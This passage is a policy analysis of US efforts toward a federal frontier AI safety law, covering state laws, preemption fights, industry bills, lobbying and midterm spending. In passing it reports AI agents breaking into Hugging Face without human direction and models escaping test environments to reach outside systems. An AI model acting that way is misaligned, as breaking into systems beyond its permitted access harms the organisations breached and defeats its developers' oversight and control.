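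The simplest explanation for the lack of a law in 2026 is that House leaders and the president did not want one. That makes the year a weak test of the other three explanations, because even a worse incident might not have led to a vote. Democrats will control the calendars from January, so more hearings and committee votes would show little about the incidents' effect. Republican support is a better measure, since a bill needs at least four Republican votes for cloture in the Senate.

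### What would separate the explanations

Another break-in that hurt nobody would help show whether Congress needs visible harm before it acts or whether building pressure is enough. A deadly incident would be a weaker test, because Congress would probably act in either case. If several Republicans who had stayed off the frontier bills signed on within weeks and cited the break-in as their reason, that would strongly support the build-up explanation. If Congress again responded with letters and a hearing, visible harm would seem necessary.

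The SI Force's December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors will be an early test of whether voluntary pledges have reduced pressure on Congress to pass a law. If a company misses the deadline and members who had favored voluntary measures then back a statute, the pledges had probably been holding back support for a law. If those members accept another pledge instead, their opposition to a statute would not have depended on whether the pledges worked.

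Court rulings may also provide evidence on whether a federal law is needed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California on September 29 under the state's computer-access law, and Bonta relies on the state's unfair-competition law. If judges order OpenAI to change how it tests models, opponents of a federal law can say that existing law works. If they decide that neither law covers a break-in that no human ordered, Congress would have a gap that only a new statute could fill, even without another incident.

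## State laws and the demand for a single federal rule

State laws can push Congress to act even when nothing has gone wrong. In 2014 Vermont, a state of about 625,000 people, required food companies to label products made from genetically modified crops. Two years later many of the country's largest food companies, which had spent heavily to defeat such labels in other states, accepted a national labeling law to get rid of Vermont's. If AI developers make the same choice, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois could do more to produce a federal law than the break-ins of 2026.

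### Why companies ask for regulation

A company that sells one product nationwide can usually tolerate a mild law in one state. When several states pass laws, it has to run a different process for each or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Complying with a federal law may then cost less than complying with the state laws it would replace. So a company that once would have opposed a federal law offers to accept federal duties, provided Congress bars the states from adding their own.

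In the 1980s, the legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that the first significant federal air pollution laws came partly from carmakers and soft coal producers, who faced state rules that were inconsistent and getting stricter (recounted in DeShazo and Freeman 2007, *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*). The carmakers got most of what they wanted in 1967, when Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California, which already had some.

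DeShazo and Freeman call this process defensive preemption and add that state laws also lead supporters of regulation to seek federal legislation. Environmental groups want to bring lagging states up to a minimum standard. State governments want to spread the cost of regulation and stop neighbors from attracting their industries with looser rules. Companies then ask for a federal ceiling on regulation while their critics ask for a federal floor, so state laws can create strong demand for a federal statute but leave Congress with no agreement on what it should contain.

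DeShazo and Freeman chose climate policy as their example, and in 2007 they expected a federal climate law soon, probably with a cap on emissions and a market in permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress has not enacted one since.

In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) explains the failure differently. He argues that Congress sets national environmental standards when most states gain from them. By 1970 the older industrial states were already cleaning up their air, and a federal minimum protected their factories from competitors in less developed states. A climate law would have favored the minority of states that relied on hydroelectric and nuclear power and raised costs in the majority that burned coal or gas.

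By Johnston's reasoning, a frontier AI law should meet less regional resistance than a climate law, because a handful of companies would bear the cost and most states have none of them. Most states also would not gain much. A state that regulates frontier models doesn't need Congress to protect its own developers from rivals in laxer states, because its law can apply to any company that offers a model there. Without a regional coalition on either side, the case for a federal rule depends mostly on how much the state laws bother the companies.

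### Vermont's labels

Vermont's law required labels on genetically engineered food from July 1, 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Food companies could not easily keep unlabeled boxes out of one small state, because they shipped to regional warehouses that served several states. They sued without success and turned to Congress.

Their first bill would have overridden state labeling laws and left labels voluntary. The House passed it in July 2015, 275 to 150. In March 2016 a similar bill got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Within days General Mills said it would label its products nationwide, since it could not make separate packages for Vermont.

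Senators Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, then agreed on a mandatory national disclosure rule. Companies could comply with words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Supporters of Vermont's law objected that few shoppers would scan a code. The Senate passed the bill 63 to 30, six days after Vermont's law took effect. The House followed, and President Obama signed it on July 29.

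The food companies got a federal limit on state labeling rules only after they accepted a federal labeling requirement in return. The 15 votes gained between March and July are the best measure of how much that concession helped. Vermont's deadline also mattered, because companies were printing more labels every week that Congress did not act. The Agriculture Department did not require full compliance with the federal rule until 2022, so for several years shoppers had neither Vermont's mandatory label nor a federal one.

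### Chemicals and a divided ceiling

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) so little usable power that the agency restricted only a handful of existing chemicals in four decades. In response, states wrote their own rules. Washington State restricted certain flame retardants, and Minnesota banned bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, from baby bottles. Retailers also began dropping products. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, published principles for a new federal law.

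Congress took another seven years, and much of the argument concerned the states. Senator Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, fought early drafts because they would have displaced her state's rules. The final act, which the House passed 403 to 12 in May 2016, preserved state restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016, and older laws such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic substances. States could still restrict chemicals that the EPA had not examined, but once the agency decided on a chemical, its decision generally displaced new state limits on the same uses.

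The chemical law is a more useful model for AI than Vermont's labels. It spared older state laws and tied the loss of state power to actual federal work. A frontier bill could do the same by displacing a state's audit rule only when the federal audit rule took effect. Its weakness is delay. The law also paused new state restrictions while the EPA assessed a high-priority chemical, which critics disliked because an assessment can take three years.

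### College sports

The Protect College Sports Act shows how far a demand for uniform rules can advance a bill and where the bill can still stall. In 2019 California passed a law letting college athletes earn money from their names and images. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most college sports, had opposed the law, but as other states copied it, the NCAA asked Congress for a national standard. Some states went further by shielding their own universities from NCAA penalties.

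The bill would replace this patchwork with one set of rules on athletes' pay, according to Legal 500's *Protect College Sports Act* (2026). It would also give the NCAA and its members limited protection from antitrust suits when they enforce those rules. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Maria Cantwell sponsored it. The Senate passed it 77 to 22 on September 28.

The House had not voted on the Protect College Sports Act by December 3. Many House Democrats object to its antitrust protection, which would block many athletes' lawsuits (Associated Press, *House to debate slightly tweaked version of Protect College Sports Act*, 2026). Some House Republicans want the bill to declare that athletes are not employees, while Democrats would rather let them bargain collectively. *The PCSA Is Getting a Third Version* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Speaker Johnson promised a third text, following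 the Senate's version and one that House leaders published in November. The House passed the Senate's permitting bill unchanged on November 30, so it could still move fast when its leaders accepted a text. Any change to the sports bill would send it back to the Senate, which plans to leave on December 18, according to *Protect College Sports Act faces uncertain future as transfer portal season arrives* (2026), an opinion column that gives the bill no chance.

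The NCAA wanted protection from lawsuits as well as uniform rules, and the athletes preferred the state laws and court rulings they already had. That disagreement, rather than the dispute over state law, stopped the college sports bill in the House. KSL's *Election over, the clock starts ticking again on landmark college sports bill* quotes Ramogi Huma, who leads a players' group, hoping that the election "tanks the bill". AI developers could face the same opposition if they asked for protection from liability along with a federal ceiling on state rules. Many safety groups would then choose to keep the state laws they have.

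### Why privacy never produced a federal law

Privacy is the strongest evidence against the idea that state laws push Congress to pass a federal one. California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and about 20 states had general privacy laws by the end of 2025. Companies complained about the differing state rules and asked Congress for a single standard, but Congress did not pass a general privacy law.

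Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in July 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws. California officials objected that it would weaken their law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said she shared the concern. She did not bring the bill to the floor. In 2024 the same committee canceled a meeting on a successor bill shortly before it was due to start.

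Differences among the state privacy laws were also easier to manage than the complaints suggested. Most states that followed California passed milder laws similar to Virginia's 2021 law, which gave consumers rights to see and delete their data but did not let them sue. A company that had built a system for California and Virginia could extend it to a new state at modest cost, so each additional law did not make compliance much harder.

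In December 2025, many Democrats made the same objection to children's online safety bills, saying the bills would "wipe out" stronger state laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

How the state rules worked mattered more than how many states passed them. Vermont's labeling law forced food companies to change every package, which every customer could see, while twenty state privacy laws mostly added legal work that few customers noticed. Differing state laws push an industry to seek a single federal rule when they change its product or threaten to, so the state AI laws are better judged by their effect on the product than by their number.

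### How much the state frontier laws conflict

Governor Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a much stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois legislators approved S.B. 315 in 2026. The table draws on CSIS's comparison.

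| | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (S.B. 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Outside evaluation** | Optional; developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional; developer must disclose whether it used one | Mandatory |
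| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | None | Yes |
| **Who has duties** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers and outside evaluators |

All three laws require a safety plan, and they define a catastrophe much as the FRONTIER Act does.

A developer could comply with all three state laws at once by writing one safety plan, sending every incident report within 72 hours, hiring an evaluator to satisfy Illinois, and protecting whistleblowers in all its offices. The comparison shows no state forbidding what another requires. The developer would still have to make extra filings, deal with separate officials, and argue over whether an event counts as an incident in each state, but this would be a minor burden for a company with $500 million in revenue.

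State legislators kept these laws light partly because companies resisted anything harsher. New York's early text would have covered models that copy the abilities of a larger one at low cost, but legislators dropped that provision and adopted California's threshold. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed and that the ones that passed resemble what large developers already do. This makes a federal bill's content easier to settle, because Congress can copy duties that companies have accepted. But if companies can comply with three state laws at little cost, they have little reason to accept a stricter federal law to escape them, which makes quick passage less likely.

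The patchwork of state AI laws is harder to manage outside the frontier laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that Schruers leads, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That is about one in nine, several times the share of bills that Congress enacts. As an example of conflicting laws, Schruers said at the December 1 panel that some states make websites verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do it. A federal law on frontier safety would not resolve that conflict, because it would not cover age verification.

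Companies can also press a state to weaken or drop its law, which is easier than getting an act of Congress. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast reports both the lawsuit and the signing. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Pressure on states does not always work. CCIA opposed Connecticut's S.B. 5 at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, but he signed it.

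### The failed moratoriums

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Because the Senate was using reconciliation, Senator Ted Cruz had to tie the ban to the budget, so he rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money.

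Some Republicans objected to the plan, as did Democrats. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists. She then withdrew her support and offered an amendment to remove the provision. On July 1, the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep the ban.

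The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once he saw that he had lost, and other supporters had no reason to defend a doomed provision. *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America*, from the investor-run State of AI Report, says that the appetite for preemption had not died but had "lost its legislative vehicle". The appetite did survive, but the ban failed because it lacked votes, even though the budget bill needed only a simple majority and Republicans held 53 Senate seats. Their leaders were unlikely to find an easier bill to attach it to.

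Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on November 19 that Republicans were circulating new language. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was looking for a place to put it, and Trump publicly urged Congress to act. A defense bill would normally need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats could block the language. In early December Scalise conceded that the bill was not the right place for it, and Congress enacted the bill without a ban. Lau and colleagues quote Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union as saying the Republican-led Congress had now rejected the idea "not once, but twice".

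Trump's executive order of December 2025 followed within days. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said his state would go on regulating AI regardless.

The June 2026 House draft was the first serious attempt to offer something in exchange for a freeze on state laws, but within two weeks 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against its three-year freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), they predicted that the technology industry would use such a provision in court to strike down other state measures. Supporters had by then cut the proposed freeze from ten years to five and then to three, and by November Trahan was ready to give it up.

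### Why the ceiling lost

The moratorium proposed to Congress in 2025 would have taken the power to regulate AI away from the states and given the public nothing in return. Opponents of Vermont's law had also tried to override the states without offering anything in return, and their first bill failed in the same way. A member who voted for the moratorium would have had to explain why nobody should regulate AI for ten years, which is harder than arguing about who should regulate it.

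The ban covered nearly all AI regulation, so it also drew opposition from people who had no interest in frontier models. It threatened laws on fake sexual images, children's chatbots, election deepfakes and musicians' voices, each of which had its own supporters, many of them Republican. When Cruz added exceptions, he invited arguments over whether each one was wide enough, and those arguments finally lost him Blackburn's support.

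Republican state officials were the most damaging critics, because Democrats alone could not have stopped the budget bill. The conflict among Republicans was sharp in Utah, where State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent.

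The Utah primary suggests that a Republican can sponsor a frontier AI law, anger the White House and still advance. A single race can't show that voters punished anyone for opposing AI rules, and the campaign surely covered other subjects. The episode also helps explain why Maloy, a Utah Republican in Congress, wants a federal floor.

Timing also hurt the chances of a federal ceiling on state laws. When Republicans controlled both chambers, they did not offer strong enough duties to win Democratic votes. By the time the bargain improved in mid-2026, the break-ins had made weak rules harder to defend, and Democrats, who expected to gain seats, had less reason to settle.

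### The argument for a ceiling

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to determine what three frontier laws cost.

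Schruers argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that these businesses may leave a state rather than comply with its law. That is plausible for rules on hiring software or chatbots, but the argument is weak for frontier laws because California and New York exempt any developer with less than $500 million in revenue.

A better justification for federal preemption is that a company trains a frontier model once and releases the same model everywhere, so one state's restrictions on training become policy for the whole country. People in Texas would be affected by the decisions of California legislators they cannot vote out. The dangers also cross state lines, and some oversight work, such as testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon, may need classified information that states do not have. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal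 government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith.

### The argument for a floor

Supporters of a federal floor worry less about the rules Congress would write this year than that it would fail to add new ones later. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". If a new danger appeared after Congress had set a ceiling, states could not respond, and Congress would have to pass another law.

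States have corrected their laws faster than Congress has. Congress took 40 years to fix its 1976 chemical law, while Colorado replaced its AI act within two years and New York revised its frontier law within months of Hochul signing it. Both states weakened their laws, which industry should count in their favor, because a state that can correct itself quickly can remove bad rules as well as add good ones.

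Butler, of EPIC, says Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then apply the ordinary rule that federal law overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both. That would remove direct conflicts, but requirements could still accumulate. The Clean Water Act sets a floor, meaning a federal minimum that states may exceed, and ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that advises on public health law, notes that states have used this freedom to set stricter water standards. Companies are right that a floor guarantees some variation among states.

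How much state laws would vary depends on the federal standard. If Congress required audits and 72-hour reports, a state would gain little by passing its own version, and many legislators would turn to other subjects. A federal law that required only a published plan would give states strong reason to add to it. If states can exceed the federal standard, the industry therefore has an incentive to prefer a fairly strong federal law to a weak one, provided it believes that states would then hold back, though there is no guarantee that they would.

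The floor also gives companies less reason to support the bill. Food companies accepted a mandatory federal GMO label in 2016 because it overrode Vermont's, but Trahan's revision would leave the strictest state laws in place. A compromise could give companies part of what they want. Congress could keep existing state laws and limit new ones, as it did for chemicals, or let one state set stricter rules that others may copy, as it did for cars. Under the second option, if that state were California, developers would face two possible standards instead of 50.

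### What the 2027 sessions could change

State legislatures could pass enough differing AI laws that the industry again demands a single federal rule. Most legislatures meet in the first half of the year, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, after flipping six in November. They also took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. The administration's pressure on Republican legislatures worked in Utah, but it will have less effect in those states.

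Two bills that CSIS examined suggest how state laws could diverge. Massachusetts S. 2630 closely follows California's law and would add little. Michigan H.B. 4668 would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and at least $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous year. It could reach companies that the $500 million revenue test leaves out, and it would require outside evaluation. But its sponsors may have to cut the lower threshold, as New York did. Fiefia, now a state senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill and is considering mandatory audits.

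Laws passed in the spring of 2027 would mostly take effect in late 2027 or 2028. Vermont's governor signed the labeling law in May 2014, and Congress replaced it 26 months later, with most of the movement coming in the last four months. A similar delay after a harsh state AI law in 2027 would mean a federal response in 2029. Companies could move sooner if several states acted together. But at the December 1 panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement.

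If another state copied California's law, little would change. But a state that required a license before release, or made developers pay for harm their models caused, would force companies to change how they launch products nationwide. Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food had a similar effect on cereal boxes.

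## What the AI companies ask for and how they spend

Two of the largest frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked Congress for binding safety rules, and Anthropic has drafted a bill. Their proposals are the best evidence of which federal law companies would accept in place of state laws. But people who run or invest in AI companies have also spent tens of millions of dollars to elect candidates who favor lighter rules, so the proposals need to be compared with that spending.

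### OpenAI's request

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" seven weeks after the company admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for common testing, independent assessment, clear incident-reporting rules, and shared ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. He wanted the rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems, and he did not want them used to restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

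He urged Congress to act before it adjourned and promised not to hold out for a perfect bill. He endorsed four California bills by number, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to support, but named no federal bill that the company would back. Supporting a bill means accepting its text, including the parts a company dislikes, so a general call for regulation commits the company to much less.

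OpenAI has both supported and opposed AI regulation. In May 2023, Altman told senators that a federal agency should license the most capable models. The company later opposed California's S.B. 53. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI asked California to add rules to that law, and an expert questioned whether safety was its only motive. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on the company's September list.

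That criticism is mostly fair, but one of Lehane's requests would add a duty. Developers would have to give prompt written notice to any organization whose security their models had bypassed, if the models reached protected systems or confidential information. This would help victims more than the public. California's attorney general says OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, and private notices to victims would not have changed that. Lehane also supports federal reports on other serious incidents, though OpenAI is still working out which incidents should count.

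OpenAI also has a fallback if Congress does nothing. Lehane calls it "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards and Congress later writes them into federal law. The company says it supports the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If those laws stay similar, OpenAI can operate under them for years, so it has less reason to push hard for a federal law.

OpenAI also differs from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors on who should regulate. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety, a role the FRONTIER Act does not give it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared alongside the Obernolte and Trahan draft, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

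### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published a more detailed proposal that month (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover any company that trains models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The proposal would therefore cover a laboratory that spends heavily on research but has no revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties would not apply to such a laboratory.

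Developers would publish a safety plan, a report on each significant new model and a broader risk report every six months. They would report critical incidents to the government within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would need at least one independent evaluator with access to the developer's unredacted reports and most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review and say where it disagreed with the company.

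Anthropic was less definite about stopping a dangerous model. It listed fines, bans on new releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It also suggested that an agency might have to sue to obtain these remedies, but could take provisional measures in an emergency, which would lapse unless a court upheld them.

Anthropic said Congress should override state rules only if it enacted a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only in the areas that law regulates. This was consistent with its earlier conduct. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

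### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the investors

Microsoft and Google have both favored federal rules, but different ones. In 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for licensing the most capable models. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Both positions predate the incidents of 2026, so neither is a reliable guide to how the companies would respond to a particular bill now.

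Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in signing the voluntary White House accord of September 29, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Signing does not show that a company opposes a statute, since two of the signers had already asked for one. xAI's suit over Colorado's AI law and the super PAC that Meta set up reveal more about the companies' positions. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one aim of Meta's super PAC was to counter state regulation of AI.

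CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has argued for one national rule. Broadband Breakfast notes that it was not among the nine organizations whose praise for the FRONTIER Act Trahan's office published in July, when the bill still had a federal ceiling. CCIA's absence doesn't prove that it opposed the bill, but it evidently did not rush to support the closest thing to what it had been asking for.

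The investors' main political vehicle is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs whose organizers also say they want a law. Leading the Future (2025) promised to support candidates who would advance a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". OpenAI could have used the same words, so it is hard to tell from a call for a national framework which duties its author would accept. Leading the Future mainly wants federal rules in place of state ones, and its statement contains nothing about audits, incident reports or power to stop a model.

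### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, and the company confirmed it that day. The draft would turn much of the June framework into law, including safety plans, reports on new models, whistleblower protection and incident reports to the Commerce Department.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the government could suspend a model under the bill. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each laboratory and its frontier models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.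 No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend it.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

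| | Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm that justifies stopping a model** | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Imminent catastrophic risk, defined with the same figures |
| **Who stops it** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce; the developer can then ask for a hearing and appeal |
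| **Outside evaluators** | Register with the department; no license | Need a government license, which they can lose |
| **Evaluator's warning of imminent risk** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **Updating the rules** | Almost no power for the department | The department writes minimum requirements |
| **State law** | Ceiling in three areas, and limits on state orders to suspend a model | Ceiling in three areas; states help enforce the federal law |

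Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that, under the bill, officials could not block a model likely to kill only a few people. The criticism is sound, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, since both bills take the same figures from California's law. Anthropic's draft is weaker for other reasons.

### What the critics objected to

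The judge's role drew the strongest objections. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, because the department could not bring the case without alleging an imminent catastrophe. Delay is a bigger problem, because a model that has escaped its developer's control could do great damage while lawyers argue about the evidence.

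Calvin also thought the draft could leave the public less protected than it is now. State courts can already order companies to stop dangerous conduct, but the draft appeared to bar them from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only one federal court could then suspend a model on those grounds, and it would have to apply a demanding test.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that evaluators without a license they could lose would compete to sell laboratories the cheapest and least troublesome audit. To address this danger, Anthropic had suggested in June that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies. Neither licensing nor such an assignment system appears in published accounts of the draft.

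Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier law in the state legislature, said that under Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law, the draft should not have displaced any state law. He found it weaker than the June framework and, on some points, weaker than existing state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, saw the draft as an attempt to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to pass preemption.

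David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the opposite complaint, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. He thought the lower threshold for a frontier model would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. If the draft kept the framework's other test, a company would also need $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending to be covered, which few startups have.

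### The defense and the company's answer

Bullock also gave the best defense of the draft. He called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though he preferred the FRONTIER Act. The draft was weaker mainly in the department's powers to write rules and to shut down a model. He said those are the powers that a president hostile to one company could most easily abuse, so even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit them.

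Anthropic had reason to worry about such a president. The administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, and the June export controls kept its two models offline for 19 days, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a company from another such shutdown only if the requirement also limited export controls. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says it would not. His statement seems to conflict with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model, and a court might have to decide which is right.

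Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces Cimino's October 18 reply to the critics. Cimino described the draft as discussion language for a few congressional offices that had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption section to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic would revisit the harm thresholds and was working on requirements for evaluators.

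Cimino also listed two additions that followed the summer's break-ins. A court could halt a laboratory's internal use of a model, and developers would have to report when a model broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems. The reporting rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which fell far below the threshold for blocking a model. Hashim, who dislikes the bill, says its rules on company security and containment failures are good.

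Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof by comparing the blocking power with emergency powers over workplace hazards and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. A similar compromise could let a judge act within hours on the department's evidence and hear the company afterwards. This would be close to the provisional measures in Anthropic's June framework and would keep the protection against political abuse.

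A company's first draft is an opening offer, so Anthropic might accept a stronger law than the one it wrote. But a member of Congress who wants to weaken the FRONTIER Act can now cite Anthropic's bill as support, and Anthropic is the developer best known for warning about AI.

### Lobbying

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

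Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying over nine months and OpenAI spent $3.75 million, including the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Older companies have long spent as much or more. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

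The filings list lobbying subjects but do not break down spending by bill, and many of the subjects have little to do with frontier safety. Anthropic listed children's online safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centers. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Nvidia lobbied on export controls and 6G networks. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was meant as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry. The filings are consistent with her account, but also with companies lobbying for a law.

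### The super PACs

Election spending was far larger, and AI money went to both sides. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, although its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. The network includes a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, so filings show only part of its funding. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter oversight. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) reports that Public First's main committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's share is about seven times what the company spent on lobbying in nine months.

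| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| **Main donors** | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| **Midterm spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| **Candidates who won seats in Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled in early November | 10 of 17 |
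| **Bores primary, New York** | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports WIRED's finding that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina was one of those who lost. Estimates of how much the network and its allies spent on her range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million, depending on which committees reporters count.

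The network had its clearest success in June, when Bores lost his primary for a House seat. Public First spent almost twice as much to support him as Leading the Future spent against him, so money alone cannot explain his defeat. But other legislators could see that sponsoring an AI law might bring millions of dollars in attack ads.

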